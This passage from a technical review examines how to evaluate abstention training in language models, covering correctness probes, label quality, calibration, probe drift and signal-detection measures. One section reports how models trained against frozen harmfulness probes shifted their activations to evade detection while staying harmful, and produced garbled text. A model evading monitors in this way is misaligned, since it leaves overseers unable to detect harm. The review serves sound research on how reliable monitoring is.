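This correction changes the reading of Ling and colleagues' main result on forced answers. They re-asked the true-or-false problems that models had answered "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the abstention was "a bias rather than an inability". But with two options, a model would get 66% right by knowing 32% of the answers (2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32) and guessing the rest. On this reading, about a third of the abstentions withheld an answer the model could work out, and two thirds were reasonable. These were logic problems, and the models had not gone through abstention training with a probe, so the proportions may not carry over to factual questions.

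Answer options should be used only to test what a model knows when it abstains, not to measure how often it abstains. The same three models declined 34.5% of the true-or-false problems on average but at most 7.4% of the questions in any of four multiple-choice sets.

### Who grades the answers

Suppose a judge model labelled the probe's training data and tends to accept answers that repeat common misconceptions. Out of 1,000 answers, 300 are wrong, and the judge accepts 60 of those. A probe that learned the judge's labels perfectly gives those 60 high scores. If the same judge grades the test, the probe appears to be right every time, but an exact checker would find it right 94% of the time. Prasad and colleagues' probes, for example, learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that model's grades could not reveal errors the probes had copied from it.

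Overlaps like this are easy to create by accident. In testing one of their methods, Becker and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to verify the claims that went into the training data and to verify the trained model's claims during evaluation. For their most successful method, a different model prepared the data. Zhang and colleagues used one large model both to write example searches for training and to judge answers during reinforcement learning, and they warn that such judges may favour certain styles or mainstream views. A judge from another developer helps, but two models trained on much the same web text may share misconceptions. Reference answers checked by people, or an exact checker where the task allows one, are safer.

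Reference answers can be faulty as well. In An and Xu's example, the reference answer to a question about Coca-Cola's juice brand is just "maid", so a strict comparison would reject "Minute Maid". They accept a match in either direction, which solves this case. But looser matching can cause other errors. Zhu and colleagues' rule accepts any response that contains a listed answer, so it would accept "either 1882 or 1892" if either year were listed.

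Even random label errors can lower a probe's measured AUROC by more than the error rate suggests. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and a perfect probe gives every right answer one score and every wrong answer a lower one. If 5% of the labels in each group are reversed, the answers labeled "wrong" consist of 190 wrong answers and 40 right ones, and the probe's measured AUROC drops from 1.00 to 0.91.

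The researcher should recheck both the cases where the probe and the labels disagree and a random sample of those where they agree, preferably without seeing the probe scores. Rechecking only the disagreements biases the result, because every correction favours the probe.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration concerns whether the scores are accurate as probabilities, which the AUROC does not measure. Among answers that score about 0.8, about 80% should be right. To measure it, the researcher sorts the answers into bins by score and computes

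calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy in bin b − mean score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. In the example with 400 declined questions, the answers scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time in both columns. Those scored 0.3 are right 30% of the time in the left column, so the error is 0. In the right column they are right 90% of the time, so the error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

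Low calibration error isn't enough either. If a model is right 60% of the time, a probe that scores every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, responds to both kinds of failure. It is the average squared difference between the score p and the grade y, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

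B = (1/N) · Σ (p − y)².

In the earlier birth-year example, the probe scored the three right answers 0.95, 0.90 and 0.35 and the two wrong ones 0.80 and 0.20. The squared differences between these scores and the gold labels (1 for right, 0 for wrong) are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.4225, 0.64 and 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.223, where lower is better. Scoring every answer 0.6, the model's actual accuracy, would give 0.240. The probe is barely better than that constant, despite an AUROC of 0.83, mostly because it gave the wrong year for Milne a score of 0.80. Halving all the probe's scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises the Brier score to 0.286, which is worse than the constant.

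A constant prediction equal to the model's accuracy, a, has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. If training changes how many forced answers are right, the probe's Brier score can therefore improve without the probe becoming more informative. Reporting the probe's score next to a(1 − a) for the same answers makes this visible.

Using all three measures also helps identify what went wrong. If AUROC stays high while calibration fails, the probe still ranks answers correctly and its scores only need rescaling. If AUROC falls to 0.5, no rescaling that keeps the order of the scores can restore it. In the collapsed Countdown model, the probe clearly failed on calibration, but its AUROC is unknown.

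### Stale labels

Much of the work on abstention labels each question as known or unknown only once, before training. An and Xu call a question known if the initial model answers it correctly and unknown otherwise, then test whether the trained model answers the known questions and declines the unknown ones. But training can change which questions a model can answer, so these labels can be wrong for the trained model.

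Suppose the initial model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. During training it forgets 60 of those answers and learns 40 new ones. Afterwards it answers exactly the 580 questions it can now get right and abstains on the rest.

| | Questions | Model's decision | Decision according to old labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 540 | answers | answer | yes |
| Forgotten | 60 | abstains | answer | no |
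| Learned | 40 | answers | abstain | no |
| Wrong before and after | 360 | abstains | abstain | yes |

This perfect abstainer scores only 90% against the old labels. A model that followed the old labels exactly would score 100%, although it would be the worse model, answering the 60 forgotten questions wrongly and withholding the 40 right answers it had learned. The old labels also overstate a probe's performance. A probe that perfectly separates the initial model's right answers from its wrong ones, with one score for each group, has an AUROC of 1.00 against the old labels but 0.89 against the trained model's own answers.

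An and Xu's results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. After their training, which also rewarded correct answers, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on 5,584 held-out Pararel questions rose from 48.8% to 59.4%. At least 10.6% of the questions, or about 590, must therefore have gone from wrong to right, though part of the gain may come from the different prompt format used after training. Their table of possible outcomes has no cell for questions that change from wrong to right. They acknowledge that their measures require knowing what the model knew before training.

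Stale estimates can also affect the training itself. Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's success rate p on each question once, before abstention training. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and declining earns a basic reward of 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting between 0 and 1. If p = 0.3 and γ = 1, declining earns 0.7. If the model's success rate on that question later rises to 0.6, answering earns only 0.6 on average, so the reward still favours declining a question the model would usually get right. At γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best for them, declining earns about 0.21, so the reward favours answering in this example. A further penalty adjusts the reward when the model declines too often, but it depends on the refusal rate across a whole batch and doesn't update p for individual questions.

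### How much does knowledge change during training?

Zhu and colleagues named these changes "knowledge flow" in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, to see what ordinary training would do without teaching it new facts. They report that on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, correctness improved for 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5.

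On MMLU, "correctness" is the probability that the model gives to the right option, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement, and the 69% doesn't show how many wrong answers became right. The paper's appendix also shows that only about 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above improved, so some of the effect could come from the model's probabilities becoming less extreme, with low ones rising and high ones falling. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of right answers among ten samples, the equivalent figure was only 12% to 23%, depending on the amount of training.

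Another of their results is firmer evidence that the answers themselves changed. They fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 TriviaQA questions with the original answers and no "I don't know" targets, and wrong answers on the test questions rose from 33.2% to 38.1%. The initial model had answered every question, so at least 4.9% of the questions must have gone from right to wrong. When they trained the model to decline questions it had got wrong, right answers fell from 66.8% to 45.4%. The model withheld some of those missing answers and may have forgotten others, and only forcing it to answer could show which were which.

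*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much larger study, compared models' answers question by question before and after further training, in almost 30 cases and on 12 public benchmarks. It counted right-to-wrong changes as forgetting and wrong-to-right changes as "backward transfer", because overall accuracy hides both. In the worked example above, accuracy falls only from 60% to 58%, although 100 answers change. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest in culture and general knowledge. When instruction-tuned models received a small amount of reasoning training, both kinds of change were small. With more data, the results were mixed.

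None of these cases involved abstention training. Neither the small-data result nor Zhu and colleagues' TriviaQA result can replace regrading. The first might suggest that a short round of abstention training would leave most labels valid, but the second suggests otherwise. Harmon and colleagues also caution that apparent forgetting may be a failure to elicit an answer. For example, some models trained on code gave a number where the test expected a letter, so they lost marks on questions they may still have known how to answer.

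Guessing creates further apparent changes. A model that knows 73% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest scores about 80%. If it takes the same test twice with no training in between, about 5% of the questions will go from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these accidental changes, but in this case it would remove only about 1.3 of the 5 points, because their formula uses the 20% error rate on all questions rather than the 75% error rate on guessed questions. Running the initial model twice and counting the changes would give a more direct baseline.

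### How many labels are enough?

If n independent answers have an accuracy of a, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n).

With 400 labels and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16/400), or about 4 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so 1,600 would give about 2 points. Sampling ten answers to each of 400 questions does not provide 4,000 independent labels, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

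The margin is wider for the declined questions, usually the most important part of the check, because there are fewer of them. If the model declines 60 of the 400 questions and 30% of its forced answers to those are right, the margin is about 12 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 42%. One solution is to run the model on a larger pool of ungraded questions first, then grade a larger share of the ones it declined and weight the results to correct for this. The AUROC's margin also depends on the smaller group. With 320 right answers, 80 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.80, a standard approximation gives a margin of about 0.05, so a change from 0.80 to 0.77 could easily be chance.

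Comparisons before and after training are more precise if both models answer the same questions. In the example with 60 forgotten and 40 learned answers, accuracy falls by 2 points. If each model answered a separate set of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that difference would be about 4.3 points. If both answered the same 1,000, it would be about 2.0 points, because the 900 questions whose result did not change add almost no noise. Even then, a 2-point fall is only just distinguishable from no change.

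## What does comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one show?

If fresh grades show that the old probe no longer ranks the trained model's answers, the probe has decoupled, but the grades don't show why. The model may have stopped encoding whether its answers are right, or it may still encode this in a form that the old probe's weights don't match. The second possibility is an example of representation drift, in which training changes how a model encodes information, even information unrelated to the training. To find out how much of the failure comes from drift, a researcher can fit a second probe on the trained model and compare the two.

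### Running the comparison

The comparison uses the graded forced answers from the gold-label check, split by subject into a fitting part and a test part.

1. Apply the frozen probe, with its weights w and constant b unchanged, to the trained model's activations on the test part.
2. Fit a new probe from scratch on the trained model's activations and grades in the fitting part.
3. Compute the AUROC and calibration of both probes on the test part.
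4. Run the initial model on the same test questions, grade its answers, and apply the frozen probe to them as a baseline.

Both probes should use the same layer and token and similar numbers of graded answers, or the difference between them may only reflect the amount of data. The refitted probe needs grades for the trained model's answers, because grades for the initial model's answers may be out of date.

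Applying the refitted probe to the initial model also helps. If the probe predicts correctness there too, training did not create the signal it uses.

The refitted probe is for diagnosis here, so it must not influence training. If a researcher later uses it as a reward or loss term, the next check needs a new probe and new test questions.

### Four outcomes

Let a probe "hold" if its AUROC on the trained model is close to the baseline, and "fail" if it is clearly lower.

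| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The old probe still ranks the model's answers, so it has not decoupled. |
| Fails | Holds | The old probe has decoupled, but a linear probe can still predict correctness. |
| Fails | Fails | Correctness has become harder to read at this layer and token. |
| Holds | Fails | Something probably went wrong in fitting the new probe. |

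Even if both probes still predict correctness, the model may only have become more cautious. Both probes may also be detecting the wording of difficult questions, as the frozen probe may have done from the start.

If the refitted probe still predicts correctness but the frozen one doesn't, the frozen probe's scores can't support any claim that the model has become better at abstaining. The model may still have improved, but showing that would take other evidence.

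If both the frozen and refitted probes fail, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to another layer or token or changed into a form that a linear probe can't read. The researcher should try other layers and a small non-linear probe before concluding that the model has lost the information.

A frozen probe that beats the refitted one is odd, because refitting could have chosen the old weights. The likely causes are too few labels, faulty labels or too few examples of one kind. The frozen probe's AUROC is still a lower bound on how well a linear probe can do with the available information.

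### Shifts, rotations and losses

Suppose that, along the direction the old probe reads, the average right answer lies two units from the average wrong one. Answers scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of one unit in every direction. The distance between the averages divided by the scatter is called d′, so here d′ = 2. For normally distributed scores,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This gives an AUROC of 0.92. The table shows what several kinds of change would do to the two probes.

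| Change during training | Frozen probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| All activations shift by the same amount | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The correctness direction rotates by 60° | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| The two averages move half as far apart | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Rotation by 45°, and the distance falls to 1.41 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

A uniform shift in z leaves the frozen probe's AUROC unchanged but can make its predictions wrong. If typical right and wrong answers start at z = 2 and z = −2, and every answer moves up by 3, they end at z = 5 and z = 1. These give scores of 0.99 and 0.73, so the probe predicts that both are right. Refitting only the constant b and keeping the old weights would fix this. If that version works as well as a full refit, the problem was a uniform shift.

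Rotating the correctness direction by an angle θ multiplies the frozen probe's d′ by cos θ but leaves the refitted probe's d′ unchanged, because refitting finds the new direction. A loss of information lowers d′ equally for both probes.

Inferring the cause from the two AUROCs is harder. Suppose training adds an unrelated feature, such as the length of the planned answer, to the direction the frozen probe reads. This could lower the frozen probe's AUROC to 0.76 without any rotation. If the feature is also readable elsewhere in the activations, a refitted probe can subtract it and return to about 0.92, giving the same two figures as the 60° rotation.

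Two probes fitted to the same unchanged model can have very different weights, so a large angle between the frozen and refitted probes doesn't by itself show that the model has changed. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten toxicity probes to one model, each on a different sample of 500 outputs. The average cosine similarity between their weights was 0.25, an angle of about 76°. The angle between a frozen and a refitted probe therefore needs to be compared with the angles between repeated fits on the initial model.

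### Harmfulness and honesty probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares frozen and refitted probes most directly, although its probes detect harmful and dishonest text, not wrong answers. In the harmfulness experiments, the researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which lacks a moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct without its refusal behaviour. Both models readily comply with harmful requests. The researchers fitted the probes on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset, then used them in the loss for 50 training steps.

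With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, so the probes no longer flagged the models' answers. But for every model and type of probe, harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how far an answer provides the harmful help requested.

The models evaded the probe because the activations for harmful and benign answers moved together along the probe's direction until both groups lay on the "benign" side. The two groups remained separable, so the frozen probe may still have ranked harmful answers above benign ones while failing to flag any of the harmful ones. A researcher who looked only at AUROC could have missed the failure.

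In a second set of runs, the researchers updated the probes after every training step, using the same labelled texts but the model's current activations. The boundary moved with the activations, so shifting them all to one side gave the desired probe output only briefly. Harmfulness fell substantially, and the models kept at least 95% of their original performance on general tests.

Part of this improvement came from broken text. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses at the training steps the researchers selected. Some responses reinterpreted the request; one answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. Disrupted text made up a large share, especially from Mistral. One model, asked for a strategy for posting fake Amazon reviews, repeated the request as an introduction and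 then counted up from 1. Abstention training could similarly teach a model to garble its answers to hard questions, so that it makes fewer false claims without having learned which answers it knows.

The honesty results contained no such breakdown. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with continuously updated probes and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. With only 100 prompts, the differences among the three probe results could be due to chance. For each type of probe, the researchers reported the score from the training step where honesty was highest, which probably inflates all three figures somewhat.

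After training, they fitted new linear probes from scratch. On the models trained with continuously updated probes, these reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. The original models had 0.88 and 0.89 for harmfulness and 0.99 for dishonesty. The harmfulness results for single linear probes show how little this says about behaviour:

| Probe during training | Harmfulness afterwards | New probe's AUROC, Mistral | New probe's AUROC, Llama |
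|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | High | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Still above 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Much lower | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch at each step | Much lower | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The refitted probes did equally well on the models that remained harmful and on those that didn't. A high AUROC for a refitted probe therefore shows only that the distinction is still readable, not that training improved the behaviour. A readable distinction is still useful to someone who wants to monitor the model after training.

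These refits used answers from the dataset rather than the trained models' own answers. That is reasonable for harmfulness, because a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model processes it. But a correctness probe needs to be refitted on the trained model's own answers, because models differ in which questions they answer correctly.

In one example, a trained Llama model responded to a request about a bomb with a harmless dessert recipe, and a newly fitted harmfulness probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper takes this as a sign that harmfulness remains detectable. But the recipe was harmless, so the probe may have been reacting partly to a word that often appears in harmful text.

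The choice of test texts affected AUROC more than the training did. On a test set built from MASK, a new dishonesty probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 on the original model, and 0.69 to 0.72 after training. Comparing the trained model's 0.72 with the original model's 0.99 on different texts would wrongly suggest that training had destroyed the signal.

### Drift without a probe in training

A frozen probe can fail even when no probe was used in training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested published checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Each prompt contained a list of entities and their tasks, some distracting text, and then a query about one entity's task. The probe had to identify that task at the last token of the query.

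A probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 accuracy to 0.714 during training, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. These figures are shares of correct identifications, not AUROCs. Refitting recovered roughly half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that a fixed probe becomes less compatible with later checkpoints, but they caution that the two results don't distinguish rotation from loss of information.

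The remaining 7-point loss is also uncertain. In another measurement on the same series of checkpoints, with ten pairs per prompt, a held-out probe's accuracy showed no trend. Both results come from a single training run, and their data are not yet public.

Refitted probes can also improve. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that, in an older Olmo model, a probe's accuracy on the same kind of task rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, while the model's errors on 400 prompts fell from 194 to 58. The fact is in the prompt, so the probe can improve without the model gaining any knowledge. Training may only have made the fact easier for a linear probe to read.

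The amount of drift also depends on the model. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted truth probes to unmodified models, then fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents about an invented reality. They tested the frozen probes on statements about whether people, companies and products exist. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama 3.3 70B after the same kind of training.

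The large fall in AUROC on Qwen3-14B may not be due to drift alone, because fine-tuning also changed what the model treated as real. The probability it gave that the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, was a real company rose from 3% to 53%. Even a probe that accurately tracked the model's beliefs would then have a lower AUROC against the actual facts.

### Drift depends on where the probe reads

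In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six open base models and the assistants post-trained from them, using probes that classified German texts as written by a human or an AI. Laubrock fitted a probe on one version of each model and tested it on the other, in both directions, then compared the results with those of probes fitted and tested on the same version.

At the positions of the text itself, switching models lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it lowered d′ by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. If d′ starts at 2, a drop of 0.15 lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90, and a drop of 1 lowers it to 0.76.

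The result for the text positions is less secure than it looks, because most probes on the textbook summaries and newspaper articles had already reached the highest d′ that the number of texts allowed, which would hide small losses. The short chat messages were a better test, and the largest loss for any model there was only 0.16.

The difference between positions matters because a correctness probe that predicts success before the model answers usually reads the end of the prompt. After training, the old probe was less reliable there than at any other position Laubrock tested.

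Laubrock's method also helps narrow down the cause of the loss at the answer position. Before testing a probe on a second version of the model, Laubrock rescaled that version's activations to their own average and spread. The probe was therefore not strictly frozen, but the rescaling removed simple shifts, so a shift like the one in the harmfulness experiments can't explain the loss. Some information also became less readable at that position. In four of the six model families, probes fitted and tested on the post-trained model had a d′ 0.38 to 0.90 lower than those fitted and tested on the base model, for at least one set of texts. For those models, the loss probably came from both changed encoding and weaker information.

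A frozen probe can also fail because the test texts have changed. On three of the models, Laubrock applied a probe fitted on newspaper articles to chat messages, keeping the model unchanged. On the two Gemma 3 models the median d′ was −0.46, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.37, and the result on Qwen3 was similar. The probe ranked the chats worse than chance because features that marked AI writing in the newspaper articles tended to mark human writing in the chats. Running the initial model on the same test questions keeps a researcher from mistaking this kind of failure for drift.

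### A refitted probe that does worse

Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments come closest to the odd outcome in which the frozen probe does better than the refitted one. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, to respond less toxically to toxic comments. The model wrote five responses to each comment and was trained to prefer the one scored least toxic over the one scored most toxic. The scores came from either a text classifier, one probe or ten probes. Before training, 23% of the model's outputs were toxic.

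The frozen probes in the table come from the original model and played no part in training.

| Source of the scores | Toxic outputs after training | Frozen probes' AUROC | Refitted probes' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

After training with the text classifier, the refitted probes did nearly 0.10 worse than the old ones. Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-based preferences encourage the model to keep the features the probes detect, while the classifier does not. That could explain why the first row is lower than the others, but not why the refitted probes did worse than the old ones on the same model.

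A shortage of toxic outputs might explain the gap. If the researchers fitted the new probes on 500 outputs, as they did the old ones, about 55 would have been toxic after training, compared with 115 before. The test set may also have had too few. If they tested on the same 100 prompts they used to measure the toxicity rate, it contained only about 11 toxic outputs. The margin of error on an AUROC of 0.77 would then be about 0.17, and the gap could be due to chance. Wehner and Fritz describe the results as noisy, and they trained each model only once.

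Correctness probes can run into the same shortage. If the trained model gets 95% of its forced answers right, 500 newly graded answers include only 25 wrong ones. The researcher can collect more questions until there are enough wrong answers, or fit the frozen probe again on a sample of the same size and composition to see how much its AUROC drops.

Wehner and Fritz also tried adding a probe's toxicity score to the loss in ordinary fine-tuning. Afterwards, the probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.947 for frozen probes kept out of training and 0.973 for refitted ones. They think fine-tuning lowered the scores but largely preserved their order, so a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

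Keeping a second frozen probe out of training also helps when probing for correctness. If only the probe used in training fails, the model has probably adapted to that probe. If both fail, general drift is more likely, although two probes that rely on similar features could also fail together.

### What a refitted probe may be reading

Even a refitted probe with a high AUROC may be detecting something other than the model's judgement of its own answer. Three controls deal with different parts of this problem.

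**Shuffled labels.** The researcher randomly shuffles the grades among the answers, repeats the whole fitting procedure and tests the new probe. The AUROC should be about 0.5. A higher value means information has leaked from the test questions, for example because the researcher used them to choose the best layer. With 250 examples of each kind, choosing the best of 32 layers on the test set could produce an AUROC of up to about 0.55 from random labels. Laubrock's authorship probes passed this control, with an average AUROC of 0.50.

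A probe can pass the shuffled-label control and still learn nothing beyond what the wording reveals. On the short chat messages, Laubrock's probes had a median d′ of 1.35 (AUROC about 0.83), while a classifier that used only word frequencies had a d′ of 1.73 (AUROC about 0.89). The probes' success therefore doesn't show that the models added anything to what was visible in the text.

For a correctness probe, the text-only classifier should learn from the same new grades as the refitted probe, because training may have changed which topics the model gets right. The researcher can add the activations to the text features and see whether the prediction improves. The researcher can also fit a probe on the initial model's activations to predict the trained model's grades. If this probe does as well as the refitted one, the trained model's activations are no more informative about the trained model's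 limits than the initial model's activations were.

Neither control shows whether the model uses the information. In Laubrock's tests on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", new probes perfectly separated true from false statements in the base versions of two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. But OLMo 2's answers were only moderately accurate (d′ = 0.80), and Apertus tended to rank the false statements as more likely to be true (d′ = −0.88). Supervised fine-tuning repaired the answers in both models, while the probes remained perfect. Testing whether a model acts on what a probe reads requires intervening on the activations.

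**Testing within answered and declined questions.** Abstention training creates a problem that neither of the other controls would reveal. The trained model may already encode its decision to abstain at the point where the probe reads, and that decision is related to correctness. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model answered 600 and got 90% of them right, while its forced answers to the other 400 were right 30% of the time. Suppose a refitted probe detects only whether the model is about to abstain. It scores the 600 questions high and the 400 low, which gives an AUROC of 0.82. It also agrees with every decision the model makes, so probe-measured abstention would be 100%, even though 60 of the model's answers are wrong and it withheld 120 right ones.

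To detect this, the researcher can compute the AUROC separately for the questions the model answered and those it declined. A probe that tracks only the decision to answer or decline has an AUROC of 0.50 in each group. If a probe still ranks right answers above wrong ones within a group, it must also be using other information. That information could be the wording, so the text-only baseline is needed here too.

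An AUROC near 0.50 within both groups is harder to interpret. The probe may detect only the model's decision to answer or abstain, or the model may have already used all the available information to make that decision, leaving none to separate right from wrong answers within each group. Either way, the probe adds nothing to what the decision already reveals. The groups can also be too small for a firm result. With 60 wrong answers among the 600, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.50 is about 0.08.

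The frozen probe needs the same test if its labels were used to train the model when to abstain. A stricter version fits a new probe only on questions the model answered and tests it on those it declined. Because the model answered every question used for fitting, the probe can't learn to predict correctness from the difference between answering and abstaining.

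## Is the model more discerning or only more cautious?

The graded forced answers are enough to show whether the model makes better decisions about when to abstain, which neither a frozen nor a refitted probe shows. They reveal how often the model declines questions it would get wrong and how often it declines questions it would get right.

The hit rate is the share of questions the model gets wrong when forced to answer on which it abstains when allowed to. The false-alarm rate is the share of questions it gets right when forced to answer on which it abstains. Coverage is the share of all questions the model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those. A more discerning model has a higher hit rate without a matching rise in its false-alarm rate, while both rates rise in a model that is only more cautious.

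Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, combines the two rates into one measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. This is the d′ of the previous section, applied to decisions instead of probe scores. The theory assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that its answer would be wrong, and that the model abstains when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The criterion,

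c = −½ · (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)),

shows where the threshold lies. A lower c means that the model abstains more readily.

### Four models with the same knowledge

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right when forced to answer, both before and after training. Before training, it abstains on 60 of the 400 questions it would get wrong and 40 of the 600 it would get right. The table compares this model with three that training might produce.

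| | Before training | Discerning | Merely cautious | Unrelated to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained, forced answer wrong | 60 | 320 | 204 | 160 |
| Abstained, forced answer right | 40 | 80 | 198 | 240 |
| Hit rate | 15% | 80% | 51% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 13.3% | 33% | 40% |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% | 59.8% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy | 62.2% | 86.7% | 67.2% | 60% |
| d′ | 0.46 | 1.95 | 0.46 | 0 |
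| c | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

For the discerning model, d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.133) = 0.84 + 1.11 = 1.95.

The merely cautious model's selective accuracy rose by 5 points because it declines more questions, although it separates right from wrong answers no better than before. Even with weak discrimination, it would get the declined questions wrong more often than average, so declining more of them improves its accuracy on the rest. It now gives 196 wrong answers instead of 340, but also 402 right answers instead of 560. That may be a good trade where errors do serious harm, but the model has not learned anything new about its limits.

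### Comparing models at equal coverage

A risk–coverage curve shows how much of a change in accuracy comes from caution alone. It plots risk, the error rate on answered questions (1 minus selective accuracy), against coverage as the threshold moves. The table gives three points on each of four curves for the same 1,000 questions. The two middle columns assume normally distributed evidence with equal scatter.

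| Coverage | Risk at d′ = 0 | Risk at d′ = 0.46 | Risk at d′ = 1.95 | Risk with perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40.0% | 37.8% | 33.6% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 40.0% | 32.8% | 13.3% | 0% |
| 30% | 40.0% | 27.6% | 3.1% | 0% |

The initial model and the merely cautious one lie on the same curve, at 90% and 60% coverage respectively, while the discerning model lies on a lower curve.

The table also shows why comparing selective accuracy at different coverages is misleading. A model that answers 90% of these questions must get at least 300 of its 900 answers wrong, even if it declines only questions it would have got wrong. Its selective accuracy can't exceed 66.7%, so it would rank below the merely cautious model, which scores 67.2%.

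A single set of answers and abstentions gives only one point on the risk-coverage curve. To get more, the researcher can sample ten responses to each question and rank the questions by how many of the ten are abstentions. The error rate on the 60% of questions with the fewest abstentions is the risk at 60% coverage.

Another way to match coverage is to use a separate signal. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) did this with 12 checkpoints of open models with three to eight billion parameters. When a model abstained on m questions, Moon picked the m questions whose forced answers the model had rated least likely to be correct when asked in a fresh chat. The models' actual abstentions withheld about 7 more right answers per 100 than the same number chosen this way, with a 95% interval of 1 to 12. So the models could apparently rank their answers somewhat better than their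 abstentions suggested, although Moon warns that such comparisons depended on the grader and on answers that changed between prompts. For a trained model, the initial model's confidence would be a useful baseline. If abstaining on the questions where the initial model was least confident withholds no more right answers than the trained model's abstentions do at the same coverage, the training has not improved on a simple threshold.

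### How easily caution changes

Moon's main experiment shows that abstention can change a lot for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, individual checkpoints made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as abstaining at one value of t but answering at a higher one.

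Ling and colleagues report something similar for their true-or-false logic problems. They replaced the "Unknown" option with synonyms and with random words, and concluded that the presence of an extra option, not its meaning, triggered the abstentions.

Abstention training could have the same effect as Moon's extra line. It gives the model many examples in which "I don't know" is an acceptable reply, and the model may learn to give that reply more often without learning when it is appropriate.

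Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, looked for a measure that such changes do not affect. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. They estimate it from the same four counts as d′, again assuming an underlying normal distribution. In the worked example, the index is about 0.27 for both the initial and the merely cautious model, and 0.86 for the discerning one.

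They then gave models system prompts that encouraged more or less refusal on SimpleQA. Across five models, selective accuracy rose by an average of 0.49 on a normalized scale between the least and the most cautious prompt, while the index rose by 0.07. The index's average understates how much it moved, because rises in some models cancelled falls in others. It fell by 0.19 in one model and rose by 0.42 in another. Its average absolute change was 0.18, still much less than the change in selective accuracy.

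Caution can also change between versions of a model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measured d′ and c for AI agents on tasks where they should either act or abstain. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, which means the newer model was more willing to act. It was hardly better at telling when it should act, since d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32.

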